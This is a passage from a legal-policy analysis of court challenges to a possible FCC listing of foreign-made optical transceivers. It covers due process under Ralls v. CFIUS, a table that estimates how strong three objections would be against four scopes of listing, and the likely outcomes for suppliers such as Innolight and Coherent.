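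The due process version of this argument is weaker for new models than for existing ones. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president forced it to sell wind farm projects it already owned. A manufacturer doesn't own a future FCC approval in the same way. The argument would be stronger if the FCC later stopped sales of existing modules, but its procedure for that already includes a comment period of at least 30 days.

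### How the wording changes the odds

The table gives estimates of how serious three of these objections would be for different kinds of entry if officials mainly cited the danger of Chinese sabotage.

| Entry | "The Act requires a finding about a producer" | "This is not communications equipment" | "The evidence does not fit the ban" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign-made transceivers | Strong | Fairly weak | Strong without exemptions from the first day |
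| Foreign-made transceivers for data centers only | Strong | Strong | Strong without exemptions from the first day |
| Transceivers made in China | Strong | Fairly weak | Moderate |
| Transceivers from Innolight and other named companies | Very weak | Fairly weak | Depends on the finding about each company |

A listing that named the main Chinese manufacturers would probably survive a court challenge, provided the determination gave reasons for each company. The worldwide listing in the first row has closer to even odds. The government's record in security cases favors upholding it, but the text of the Act does not.

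If a court rejected a worldwide listing, it would normally cancel the entry or send it back to the FCC. Coherent and other non-Chinese suppliers could then launch new models without exemptions. Innolight would gain much less, because officials could replace the canceled entry with one that named Innolight. The Bureau has published recent listings within days of receiving a determination, so Innolight might spend years in court and be listed again within days of winning.
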